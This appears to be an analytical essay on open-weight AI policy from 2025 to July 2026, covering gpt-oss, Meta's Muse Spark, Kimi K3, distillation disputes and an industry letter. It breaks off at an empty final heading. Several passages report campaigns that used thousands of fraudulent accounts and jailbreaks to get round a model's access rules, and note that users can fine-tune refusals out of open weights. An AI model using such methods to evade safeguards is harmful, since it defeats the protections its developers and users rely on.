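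Outsiders thought OpenAI was mostly protecting its position. Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks told Goldman that open models had become a big part of how businesses use AI, and that OpenAI wanted some of them to be its own. A bank that will not send customer records to an outside cloud would not have bought ChatGPT anyway, so OpenAI had little to lose by giving it a free model. Rao predicted a model that was "big—but not too big", in Goldman's paraphrase, because OpenAI could not let it compete with its paid products. He also thought OpenAI was "talking out of both sides" when Lehane wrote, on the day of the announcement, that open models spread democratic principles while closed ones prevent misuse.

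Lehane's two statements can both be true if they refer to different models. A company could sensibly publish a moderately capable model and keep its best one private, and OpenAI had told NTIA much the same in 2024. But a company that does this needs a rule for deciding which models to publish, and in March OpenAI offered only its usual internal risk framework. Johannes Heidecke, who worked on safety there, said in The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to release open-weight reasoning LLM without usage restrictions* that the company was looking especially at hostile fine-tuning by third parties and would not release a model that might pose catastrophic risks.

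Altman delayed the model twice. In June he put it off until later in the summer because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". On 11 July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it indefinitely to run more safety tests and look at "high-risk areas". "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", he wrote, in a post that Gizmodo reproduced. Aidan Clark, who led the research, made the same point in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025): "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI had cited irreversibility in 2020 as a reason to sell GPT-3 only through an API, but now cited it as a reason to test for longer.

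On 5 August OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 licence, after testing versions it had fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI reported that the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, a small reasoning model it had been selling since April, and that the smaller one was about as good as o3-mini. OpenAI was therefore giving away capabilities that people were paying for, but people still had to buy access to its best model, GPT-5, which it launched two days later.

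OpenAI said that open models complement its hosted ones, help researchers and smaller organisations, and suit poorer countries and sectors that cannot afford a closed model. It put no direct training pressure on the models' written-out reasoning, so that outsiders could study whether such reasoning reveals misbehaviour. It also said that capable open weights made in the United States help to "expand democratic AI rails". Altman said he was excited for the world to build on an open AI stack created in America and based on democratic values. OpenAI used no such language in its reasons for publishing GPT-2.

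Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, noted that OpenAI compared its new gpt-oss models only with its own other models, not with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's Qwen, the obvious alternatives for anyone choosing an open-weight model. She also quoted Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who had said before the release that OpenAI used only publicly known components in the models' design. Competitors who downloaded gpt-oss could learn little about how OpenAI builds its best systems, whereas DeepSeek had published the method that made R1 good.

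Of the three reasons OpenAI gave in 2020 for keeping GPT-3 closed, only one still applied in full to gpt-oss. Size no longer applied, since the larger gpt-oss model runs on one chip. The need for revenue applied less, in large part because of DeepSeek. R1 and Qwen were already free, so keeping a mid-sized model closed would not have preserved its price. The third reason, loss of control over misuse, was the same as in 2020, and DeepSeek had little effect on it. OpenAI now relied on testing before release to deal with that risk.

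### Meta moves the other way

When Altman joked about 700 million users, Rao still called Meta "the standard-bearer for open-source AI, at least in the West". Meta released Llama 4 a few days later, on 5 April, and lost much of that reputation within a week.

The release included two models, Scout and Maverick. Meta advertised that Maverick had come second on LMArena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed chatbots. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that rank, and Meta had not released its weights. LMArena said that Meta had misread its rules, and it tested the version people could download, which finished well below models that were months old. Anonymous posts also accused Meta of training on test questions, which Meta denied. Many developers found the models disappointing in ordinary use. Meta had also announced a far larger model, Behemoth,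 with about two trillion parameters, but never released it.

Mark Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding Meta's AI division. In June Meta paid about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale AI and made Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Wang had signed Meta's statement in support of Llama 2.

On 30 July Zuckerberg published a letter about what he called "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that would be far more capable than people and would help each user pursue their own aims. He contrasted this with the aim of companies that, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work centrally. He wrote that the benefits should be shared as widely as possible, but that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

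A year earlier, Zuckerberg had argued that open models were safer because more people examined them, and had predicted that Llama would lead the industry in 2025. His new letter did not explain why that argument would stop working for more capable models. Seger and colleagues had offered a decent explanation in 2023, which is that people who examine a model can find dangerous abilities but cannot remove them from copies already downloaded. But Meta had nothing close to superintelligence to withhold. On a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg gave a more practical reason. Some models were getting so large that few outsiders could run them, and he wondered whether sharing those would mainly help competitors. Meta said at the time that it would keep releasing leading open models and train a mix of open and closed ones, as it always had.

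Meta's commercial case for giving Llama away had also weakened since 2024. DeepSeek had built two of its six smaller R1 models on Llama. Meta was spending far more on researchers and data centres than in 2024, which gave it more reason to want something of its own to sell. These commercial motives explain Zuckerberg's caution at least as well as a change of mind about safety does.

Yann LeCun, Meta's most vocal defender of open release, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company. In December, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Meta was working on a successor to Llama, code-named Avocado, which it might keep closed. Bloomberg also reported that the team was using other companies' open-weight models, including Qwen and gpt-oss, to help train it. Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model, in 2026.

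### America's AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI plan, published on 23 July 2025, has a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full. The section begins with the reasons supporters of open weights had been giving since 2023, such as privacy, research access and independence from a single supplier. It then adds a newer argument, that open models could become global standards in business and research, and "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value". America therefore needed leading open models "founded on American values", according to the section.

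The administration left the decision about releasing weights to each developer and promised a "supportive environment". This meant making it easier for start-ups and academics to rent large numbers of chips for short periods, expanding a public programme that lends researchers computing power, writing a new research plan, and having NTIA encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

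NTIA's own job shows how far policy had moved in twelve months.

| | NTIA's report, July 2024 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question about open weights | Does the evidence justify restricting them? | How can America have the leading ones? |
| Policy | Monitor the risks and be ready to act | Leave release to developers and support it |
| NTIA's task | Recommend warning signs and thresholds | Promote adoption by smaller businesses |
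| Chinese models | Part of the background to the decision | The competition, to be examined for party talking points |

NTIA had not been hostile to open weights in 2024, and neither document restricted anybody, but they differ in what officials were supposed to watch for. Under NTIA's proposal, evidence that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help might have led to a restriction on weights. The plan's section on open models contains no such condition and does not mention misuse. The administration addressed weapons in other parts of the plan, where it called for national security tests of frontier models and for screening of synthetic DNA orders, a measure OpenAI had suggested to NTIA. Both are useful whether a model is open or closed, but the plan does not say what should happen if the tests find that an open-weight model, or one about to be released, is dangerous.

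Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open weights unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge America shared. R1 had weakened their argument. If the best open-weight models are already Chinese, an American company that withholds a weaker one keeps very little from China and leaves developers elsewhere to build on Chinese models. This reasoning does not support releasing a model well ahead of anything China has, and the plan does not address that situation.

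The plan also promised an evaluation of Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* noted that these models avoid subjects such as the killings in Tiananmen Square. Open weights help somewhat, because people outside the company can fine-tune the model to answer, which they couldn't do with a closed model. The American company Perplexity had fine-tuned R1 in this way in February.

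### The ATOM Project

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), liked the plan but thought it avoided the hard part. In *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, published in his newsletter Interconnects on the day the plan came out, he wrote that the executive branch can send signals but has few ways to spend money. He expected companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to release what suited them, and said American firms had published few open models because there was "not a lot of business value" in doing so. Start-ups that wanted to adapt a model, he wrote, mostly used Qwen. He saw little immediate risk that the US government would ban Qwen or DeepSeek, and was glad, because he wanted American models to win by being better.

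He had given himself about 18 months to finish what he called the American DeepSeek Project. On 4 August, the day before gpt-oss came out, he launched it as a public appeal under the name ATOM, for American Truly Open Models. Its supporters included Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. Most earlier letters had asked governments not to do something, but ATOM asked for funding and hardware for American laboratories that would each have at least 10,000 advanced chips and exist only to train open models. LAION, which like ATOM had no rival product to sell, had asked European governments for ten times as many chips in 2023.

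The word "truly" meant that the appeal asked for more than OpenAI published the next day. Lambert wanted models with open data and training code as well as weights, close to the Open Source Initiative's standard, so that academics could study how strong models are made. gpt-oss gave American businesses an alternative to Qwen, but it didn't help researchers who wanted to know how changing the training data affects a model.

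ATOM's main evidence was a chart of cumulative language model downloads from Hugging Face, grouped by the developer's country. It showed the Chinese total overtaking the American one in the summer of 2025. American models, chiefly Llama, had led comfortably a year before. Because the totals were cumulative, Chinese models must have been ahead in new downloads for some time before their total overtook the American one.

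Downloads are a poor measure of use, however. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, such as a model's small settings file. A company whose automatic tests fetch a model 200 times a day adds 200 downloads a day, while a hospital that downloads it once and uses it on thousands of patient records adds one. Someone who rents R1 from a cloud host adds none. Small models also dominate the totals because students and hobbyists can run them, and Qwen comes in many small sizes. The chart is good evidence that developers around the world were experimenting with Chinese models more than American ones by late 2025. It is much weaker evidence of which models businesses relied on, and no evidence of whether the closed American models were losing customers.

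By then the appeal's central claim had spread well beyond researchers. Delangue's VentureBeat article, *Why open-source AI became an American national priority*, presented open models as a key strategy for winning the race with China. This argument suited Hugging Face, which hosts Chinese models as readily as American ones. For an academic who had been asking for open data since GPT-NeoX, rivalry with China was the argument most likely to get attention.

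### Amodei's "red herring"

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called open-source AI a "red herring" in a podcast interview released on 30 July, the same day as Zuckerberg's letter. According to The Decoder's summary, he argued that when programmers publish source code, others can read it, understand it and add improvements that everybody shares. People who download weights can look at the numbers but cannot really tell what the model is doing, and their work doesn't accumulate in the same way. Amodei also said that when a competitor released a new model, he asked only whether it was good, and that it had not mattered that DeepSeek's was open. He said somebody still had to run such a large model in the cloud and pay for it.

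Few people answered him directly, but there are good replies to each part. Weights are not readable like code, but researchers who have them can still measure what happens inside a network. Anthropic's team does this with Claude, and outsiders cannot do the same without the company's permission.

R1 is something of a counterexample to the claim that developers' work on open-weight models doesn't build on the work of others. DeepSeek made its six small models by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so each combines the work of two companies. Its published method also helped other laboratories train reasoning models. Amodei was right that nobody merges such work back into one shared model, and Zuckerberg's comparison with Linux was flawed for the same reason. But this shows only that open weights differ from open-source software, not that they are unimportant.

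His point about the cloud was strong for R1, which takes up 671 GB at 1 byte per parameter, too much for eight 80 GB chips. The point looked weaker six days later, when OpenAI released a model that fits on one such chip. Even customers who must rent hardware can choose between competing hosts. A seller of closed models may really care only whether a rival's model is better, but its customers also care what the model costs and who sees their data.

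Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had made a different objection in June, accusing Amodei of believing that AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Huang said that anyone who wanted AI developed safely should do it in the open and not "in a dark room". Amodei angrily denied in the July interview that he had ever said such a thing, and Fortune (2025) described the quarrel as a war of words. Huang sold chips, so he had as much commercial interest in openness as Amodei had against it. His safety argument was the familiar one that open development allows scrutiny.

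Amodei's "red herring" remark was about competition, and he did not extend it to safety. In February he had told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model was worse at withholding rare information about biological weapons than any other model Anthropic had tested. He did not think it was dangerous yet, but thought that models might be soon. In a January essay, he had responded to R1 by arguing that the United States should tighten its export controls on chips so that China could not train the far larger models to come. Liang had named the same controls as his company's main obstacle. Amodei's concern about China was much closer to what Washington wanted to hear in 2025 than his concern about weapons, which the administration did not take up as a reason to limit open weights.

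## January to July 2026: Meta's closed model, Kimi K3 and talk of a ban

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its first large language model since Llama 4, and kept the weights private. People could use it free in the Meta AI app, but Meta offered the API only to selected partners. In *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Kahn (2026) noted that this made Muse Spark even more closed than rivals' models, which businesses could pay to use.

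Meta had been the largest American company to publish the weights of its best models. When it pulled back, Chinese developers faced less American competition in open-weight models. In July one of them, Moonshot AI, announced an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best American ones. By then the US government was accusing Chinese developers of copying American models, and it began to talk about sanctions.

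### Meta's reasons

Meta did not explain its decision in the launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), writing only that it hoped to "open-source future versions of the model". Mark Zuckerberg also promised new open models in the Muse family, in a Threads post quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Neither post gave a date.

Two days earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta planned to publish versions of the new models eventually, but wanted to keep some parts to itself and to check first that a release would not add new levels of safety risk. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wanted developers to have an American open model but indicated that some of the largest models would stay closed.

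Meta published its safety findings on 28 April in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help an attacker. It then lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" by training the model to refuse, detecting people who kept trying, and monitoring patterns of use over time. Wang later told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", according to telecomlive.in's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*.

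Of the three safeguards, only the refusals would remain in downloaded weights, and users can train those away. If Muse Spark was acceptable only with all three, Meta had a sound reason not to release the weights. Meta had also not done the tests that a release would require. It did not try malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed that users would not have the weights, and it postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help experts develop new biological weapons. OpenAI had tested malicious fine-tuning before it released gpt-oss.

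But Meta's figures give reason to doubt that a release would have added much risk. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-weight models on the practical obstacles to carrying out an attack. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, against 53.3 for the best of the three. That open-weight model, which anyone could already download, scored higher than Muse Spark on biological threats (56.3 to 50.0) and the same on carrying out an operation (92.0). Muse Spark may be more capable than these scores suggest, since Meta tested the version it had trained to refuse. Meta's threshold depends on how much a model could help an attacker, whereas most companies had asked NTIA in 2024 to judge open models by their marginal risk.

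The Next Web (2026) thought the more honest explanation was commercial, because a company trying to catch up loses an advantage by showing rivals its design. Muse Spark came fourth on a composite of ten benchmarks, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta claimed to have matched its older Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Publishing the weights would have revealed the network's size and design, which Meta kept secret, but not the training data or methods that may account for much of that gain in efficiency.

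Outsiders could not tell how much Meta had acted for safety reasons and how much for commercial ones, as with GPT-3 in 2020. Alibaba had also recently kept its most powerful new Qwen models private.

Many developers had built projects on Llama, and some took the news badly. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called Meta's change "a significant loss for the developer community". The software engineer Addy Osmani wrote in July that he understood Meta's caution but hoped it would reconsider. Developers could keep using the Llama files they had, but could no longer count on Meta to release better ones. Meta released an improved model, Muse Spark 1.1, on 9 July, again without weights. Fortune (2026) reported that it still trailed the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one measure of coding.

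### Gemma 4 under a permissive licence

On 2 April, six days before Muse Spark came out, Google released Gemma 4, a family of four open-weight models, under Apache 2.0. Earlier Gemma models came with a more restrictive licence of Google's own, as The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* points out.

Google's open-source team explained the change in *Gemma 4* (2026). The team promised that developers could modify the models as they wished, run them privately on their own machines, and rely on legal terms the software industry already understood.

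The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, they take up 62 GB and fit on one 80 GB chip. In its main announcement, also titled *Gemma 4*, Google reported that this model ranked third among open models on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Google described the family as a complement to its closed Gemini models.

Google was giving away good mid-sized models and selling access to its best ones, as OpenAI had done since gpt-oss. Wang's plan for Meta was similar, but Meta launched its closed model first and planned to release open ones later. By the spring of 2026, none of the three American companies offered its most capable model for download.

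### The distillation accusations

Meanwhile, companies that sold closed models were accusing Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation. In February OpenAI sent the House of Representatives a memo accusing DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. On 23 February Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

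| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic believed it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, image understanding, and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |

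Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the developers had bought access from resellers, who spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic identified the developers from internet addresses and from details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

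These details make the accusation credible, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records for outsiders to check, and it competes with all three companies. The counts are also weak evidence of how much the developers gained. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens, or about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion it used to train V3.

Stanford's Alpaca had shown that a small amount of good data can matter a great deal late in training. Anthropic went further, writing that these laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its figures make that plausible for MiniMax, which accounted for about four-fifths of the traffic, but do not show it for DeepSeek.

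DeepSeek's earlier denial, in its revised R1 paper, concerned OpenAI's models and does not cover Claude or the use of fraudulent accounts. In July, Jensen Huang of Nvidia defended distillation itself, calling it fundamental to intelligence. Anthropic also accepts distillation as a normal method and uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. Its complaint was about developers who got round its access rules to build a competitor.

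Anthropic added that models distilled from Claude would probably lack safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and that the danger would multiply if their developers published the weights. But users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, whether or not it was distilled from Claude. A company can also distil Claude and keep the resulting model closed. The disputes over distillation and open weights became linked mainly because the Chinese companies that Anthropic accused also published weights.

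### The White House memorandum

Congress and the White House took up the accusations in April. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced on 15 April, would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

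The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, sent the heads of government departments a memorandum, NSTM-4. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes a passage in which he wrote that foreign groups were "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" and using jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's restrictions). He described the groups as "principally based in China".

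The memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and, as The Next Web reported, to exploring ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. It did not punish anyone. Kratsios issued it three weeks before a planned summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, so it may also have been meant to strengthen the American position there.

In a June letter to members of Congress, Anthropic alleged that people linked to one Chinese developer had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28 million exchanges with Claude. That is many more exchanges than it had alleged for all three developers in February, which suggests that its countermeasures had not stopped the practice.

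### Washington switches off Fable 5

In mid-June the US government restricted an American model, Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic objected. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, writes that Washington "switched off" the model, which she calls Anthropic's most powerful. According to Constantin, Anthropic defended Fable 5 with the same argument that the industry letter later made for open weights. She made this criticism in late July, when Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory that had not signed the letter.

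Her comparison is only partly fair. Anthropic can correct a closed model like Fable 5 after launch, so it can object to losing that model and still worry about models that no developer can correct.

Supporters of open weights can draw a different lesson from the Fable 5 shutdown, which showed that a government can take a closed model away from everyone who has built on it, whatever the supplier wants. Until then, they had mostly warned customers that suppliers might raise prices or retire a model. Officials cannot withdraw copies of an open-weight model that are already running on other people's machines. This protects a hospital that relies on the model, but it leaves the government with far fewer options if the model turns out to be dangerous.

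### Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July, about a week before the industry letter of 24 July, and posted the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's R1. Its licence is much less permissive than R1's, and large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

Moonshot said that K3 rivalled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), K3 ranked above most, but not all, of the models those companies offered. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the launch rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI.

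For about the first ten days, Moonshot offered K3 only through its own service and had not yet released the weights. American officials were therefore reacting to the model's abilities, price and origin before anyone outside Moonshot could test what people could do with the weights.

They also had no direct way to stop the release. In 2024, NTIA had considered restrictions on publishing weights, but the US government can impose these only on developers it has power over. It could still make business harder for a Chinese developer or restrict Americans who used that developer's models.

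### What Washington was considering by 23 July

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out several such measures on Fox Business on 21 July. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* ("The open letter that never mentions Chinese AI", 2026) gives the fullest account of them. Bessent said the administration supported open-source models but not the theft of intellectual property, and that it would investigate over the following days and weeks.

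| Measure | Who raised it | What it would do | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Chinese developers | Bessent, and the House bill | Restrict Americans from doing business with them | Bessent's threat depended on finding theft; the bill had cleared a committee in April |
| Adding developers to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist | Bessent | Require a licence to export American technology to them | An option he mentioned |
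| Forced disclosure | Bessent | Make American companies tell customers that they use a Chinese model | An option he mentioned |
| Ban on business use | Policymakers whom Shepard does not name spoke of a crackdown | Make American companies stop using Chinese models | The vaguest of the four, and not among the measures Bessent listed |

Bessent said the government had found "watermarks" of American language models in several Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that lets its developer recognise the text, and another model trained on that text may reproduce the pattern. Such watermarks would be evidence that American outputs had reached the Chinese training data, but not of how they got there. DeepSeek had said that ordinary web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Anthropic's account records are better evidence of deliberate copying, if they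 are accurate.

The measures would also have affected open-weight models unequally. An Entity List designation restricts what Americans may send to a company, and would not by itself stop them downloading a file the company has posted. Sanctions could matter more for K3 than for R1, because a large American cloud company would need an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3, and sanctions could make it illegal to sign one. R1's MIT licence already lets anyone use it.

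Huxiu's commentator thought forced disclosure might hurt American start-ups more than a formal ban, even though it would not prohibit any model, because customers might leave if they learned that a product ran on a Chinese model. He also noted that Bessent was due to lead the American side in September talks with China about AI. The threats could be useful in those talks even if the government never carried them out.

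On 23 July the Little Tech Association sent the White House a letter addressed to Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its nearly 200 participants included the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. One participant warned that many start-ups might not survive if the government cut them off from Chinese open-weight models, because they would have to spend more on closed suppliers such as Anthropic.

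That warning probably overstates the danger to companies with modest needs, which could switch to Gemma 4 or gpt-oss without paying for a licence. It is more convincing for companies that need a model as capable as K3, because Google, OpenAI and Meta were all keeping their best models closed.

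## July 2026: the industry letter and Anthropic's reply

On Friday 24 July 2026, the day after the start-ups wrote to the White House, 25 companies and other organisations published a three-page letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Jensen Huang of Nvidia shared it in his first post on X and wrote that the world needs both closed and open frontier models. The post had drawn 63.2 million views by the time PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported on the dispute.

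By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed. Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply opposing a ban on open-weight models. He agreed with much of the letter, but not with its claims about safety.

### Access, competition and control

The joint letter begins with the programmers who shared their code in the 1980s, when most of the industry believed software would advance only under tight company control. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the US military and federal agencies use it. The signatories think the United States faces a similar choice about AI, and that American leadership depends less on having the best model than on getting AI into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms.

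They argue that open weights would help because start-ups, universities and public institutions could build on a strong model without training one themselves or paying frontier prices for every task. A company that sends a million requests a month to a frontier model at 10 cents each would pay $100,000. If a smaller model can handle 95% of them at 1 cent each, the bill falls to $14,500. Closed developers also sell small, cheap models, so the company could make much of that saving without open weights. But several hosts can sell the same open-weight model, so no single seller sets its price.

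The signatories expect this rivalry to spread to cloud companies, chip makers and application builders. Kimi K3 had seven hosts on the day its weights came out, which supports that expectation, but its licence requires any large host to reach an agreement with Moonshot. The signatories define open-weight models as models anyone can download, inspect, modify and run, and do not mention licences. A developer can publish weights and still use a restrictive licence to decide who may compete to sell the model.

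They make a stronger case when they write that open weights let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on one provider. Customers had just seen how little control they have over a closed model. The government order in June took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

### Openness as a route to safety

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that closed models are not inherently safe, since intruders can breach them, users can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see.

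These are fair criticisms of closed models, but they do not show that open ones are safer. An open-weight model can also fail or help a criminal, and nobody has to break in to get it. The signatories would need to compare open and closed releases of a similar model, but they do not. However, they claim only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

Their point about concentration is better. If most hospitals and banks rely on three closed models, one outage, break-in or government order can disrupt a large part of the economy. With an open-weight model, customers can move to another host when one fails. But every host runs the same file, so a flaw in the weights would affect them all, and a very popular open-weight model could become a "single point of failure" too. The economy would be safer with many different models in use, which open release makes easier but doesn't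 guarantee.

The signatories' call for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" is the weakest passage in the letter. Such protections can work for a product its maker can withdraw. With weights, the first demonstrated harm may come after thousands of people have downloaded the file, and a rule made then could stop only the next release. NTIA acknowledged in 2024 that proof of danger might arrive too late.

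### The requests, and what the signatories left out

The signatories asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted policymakers to consider the applications people build on top of models. They didn't name a sum of money or a bill, whereas LAION and the ATOM Project had said how many chips they wanted.

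The signatories did not define "premature", so a company could sign while believing that some restrictions would be justified later, or even soon. Google had told NTIA in 2024 that developers should presume against publishing the weights of some very capable models, and it could sign this letter without contradicting that position. Signing also didn't commit a company to publishing any model.

The passage on distillation is similarly broad. The signatories describe it as a normal way to improve and evaluate models, and want lawmakers to deal with unlawful extraction from closed models through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". The software developer Willison called this support for distillation the only surprising part of the letter (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). It is less surprising given that Michael Kratsios of the White House had that week accused Moonshot of building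 Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions.

The signatories did not explain what would make extraction unlawful. Using thousands of fraudulent accounts probably would. It is less clear whether a paying customer breaks the law by training a model on another model's answers when the seller's terms forbid it. OpenAI, which had accused DeepSeek of copying its models, could therefore sign the same letter as start-ups that depend on distilled models.

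The signatories never mention China, Moonshot or DeepSeek, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026), although the government was considering action against Chinese models. Their arguments about price and control apply as much to Chinese models as to American ones, but their appeal to American leadership doesn't. A government could ban American businesses from using Kimi K3, pay for American open-weight models instead, and claim to be following most of the letter.

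Huang had been more direct the day before, when he told Axios that American companies should be free to use Chinese models and that it was a misconception that these contain hidden backdoors. The letter left China out, which made it easier for companies that disagreed with him to sign. The omission also avoided an awkward comparison with Xi Jinping, who was using much the same language about openness and against restrictions (Fortune, 2026).

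### From 25 signatories to more than 270

| Date in 2026 | Signatories | Notable names by then |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Palantir |
| 25 July | 32 | OpenAI, Cisco, GitHub |
| 26 July | 50 | Google, AMD, Cloudflare |
| About 27 July | 77 | SpaceX |
| 2 August | 235 | Amazon |
| 3 August | More than 270 | Intel, Uber, Siemens, EleutherAI |

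OpenAI signed within about a day. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed the company as a signatory on 25 July, and TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* reported that it had joined "quietly". Sam Altman had said on the first day that he was "glad to see" the support for open weights. On 26 July, *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, counted 50 signatories and listed Google among the new ones.

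SpaceX, which by then included Elon Musk's AI business, joined the same weekend, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Musk had already written on X that he fully supported the letter. Amazon followed on Monday 27 July, and its cloud chief, Matt Garman, announced the decision on LinkedIn. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) reports that he thought parts of the letter needed to be defined further but supported its broad direction.

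The final list, which Microsoft published with the 3 August total, includes many companies from outside the United States, such as Mistral, SAP, Nokia and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. The Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are absent, which is unsurprising because the letter is about American leadership. Anthropic, Apple, Oracle, Salesforce and Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, are also absent. Absence is weak evidence of opposition, since Thinking Machines joined an alliance that Nvidia set up that week to promote open models.

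### What the signatories stood to gain

Nvidia had a particular reason to want more open models in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its big customers, were trying to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggested that users of open models could eventually become Nvidia's main customers. These users are often companies and regional clouds that aren't developing their own chips. Huang had said in January that open models already produced one in four tokens.

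Replit, which sells tools for building software with AI, benefits as a buyer of models. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that a ban would set "an awful precedent" and that Chinese models could push prices down. Replit had also found Kimi K3 very good at design in early tests. Palantir was building a platform for the US government on open-weight models with Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon rent out both open and closed models, so they lose if the government reduces the number of models they can offer.

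Tom's Hardware noted that the model developers among the first 25 signatories all published weights already. However, Meta had kept its two newest models closed. OpenAI and Google had even less to gain from successful open alternatives, but signing required little sacrifice because they already gave away mid-sized models and the letter did not ask them to give away better ones. OpenAI may also have feared the government more than Moonshot. It had to work closely with officials before launching GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and a ban on Chinese models would have made it more normal for officials to decide which models companies may use.

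Business interests therefore explain much about who signed, but they predicted individual decisions poorly. IT之家 repeated Forbes's explanation that Amazon had not signed because it was Anthropic's largest investor, but Amazon signed the next day.

These interests are a reason for caution about claims that readers can't easily check, such as the prediction that openness will make AI safer. They may also explain why the signatories said so little about licences, or about what developers should do before releasing a dangerous model. But they don't make the letter wrong. Nvidia's profits, for example, don't affect whether a bank can avoid dependence on a supplier by running its own model.

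### Amodei's reply

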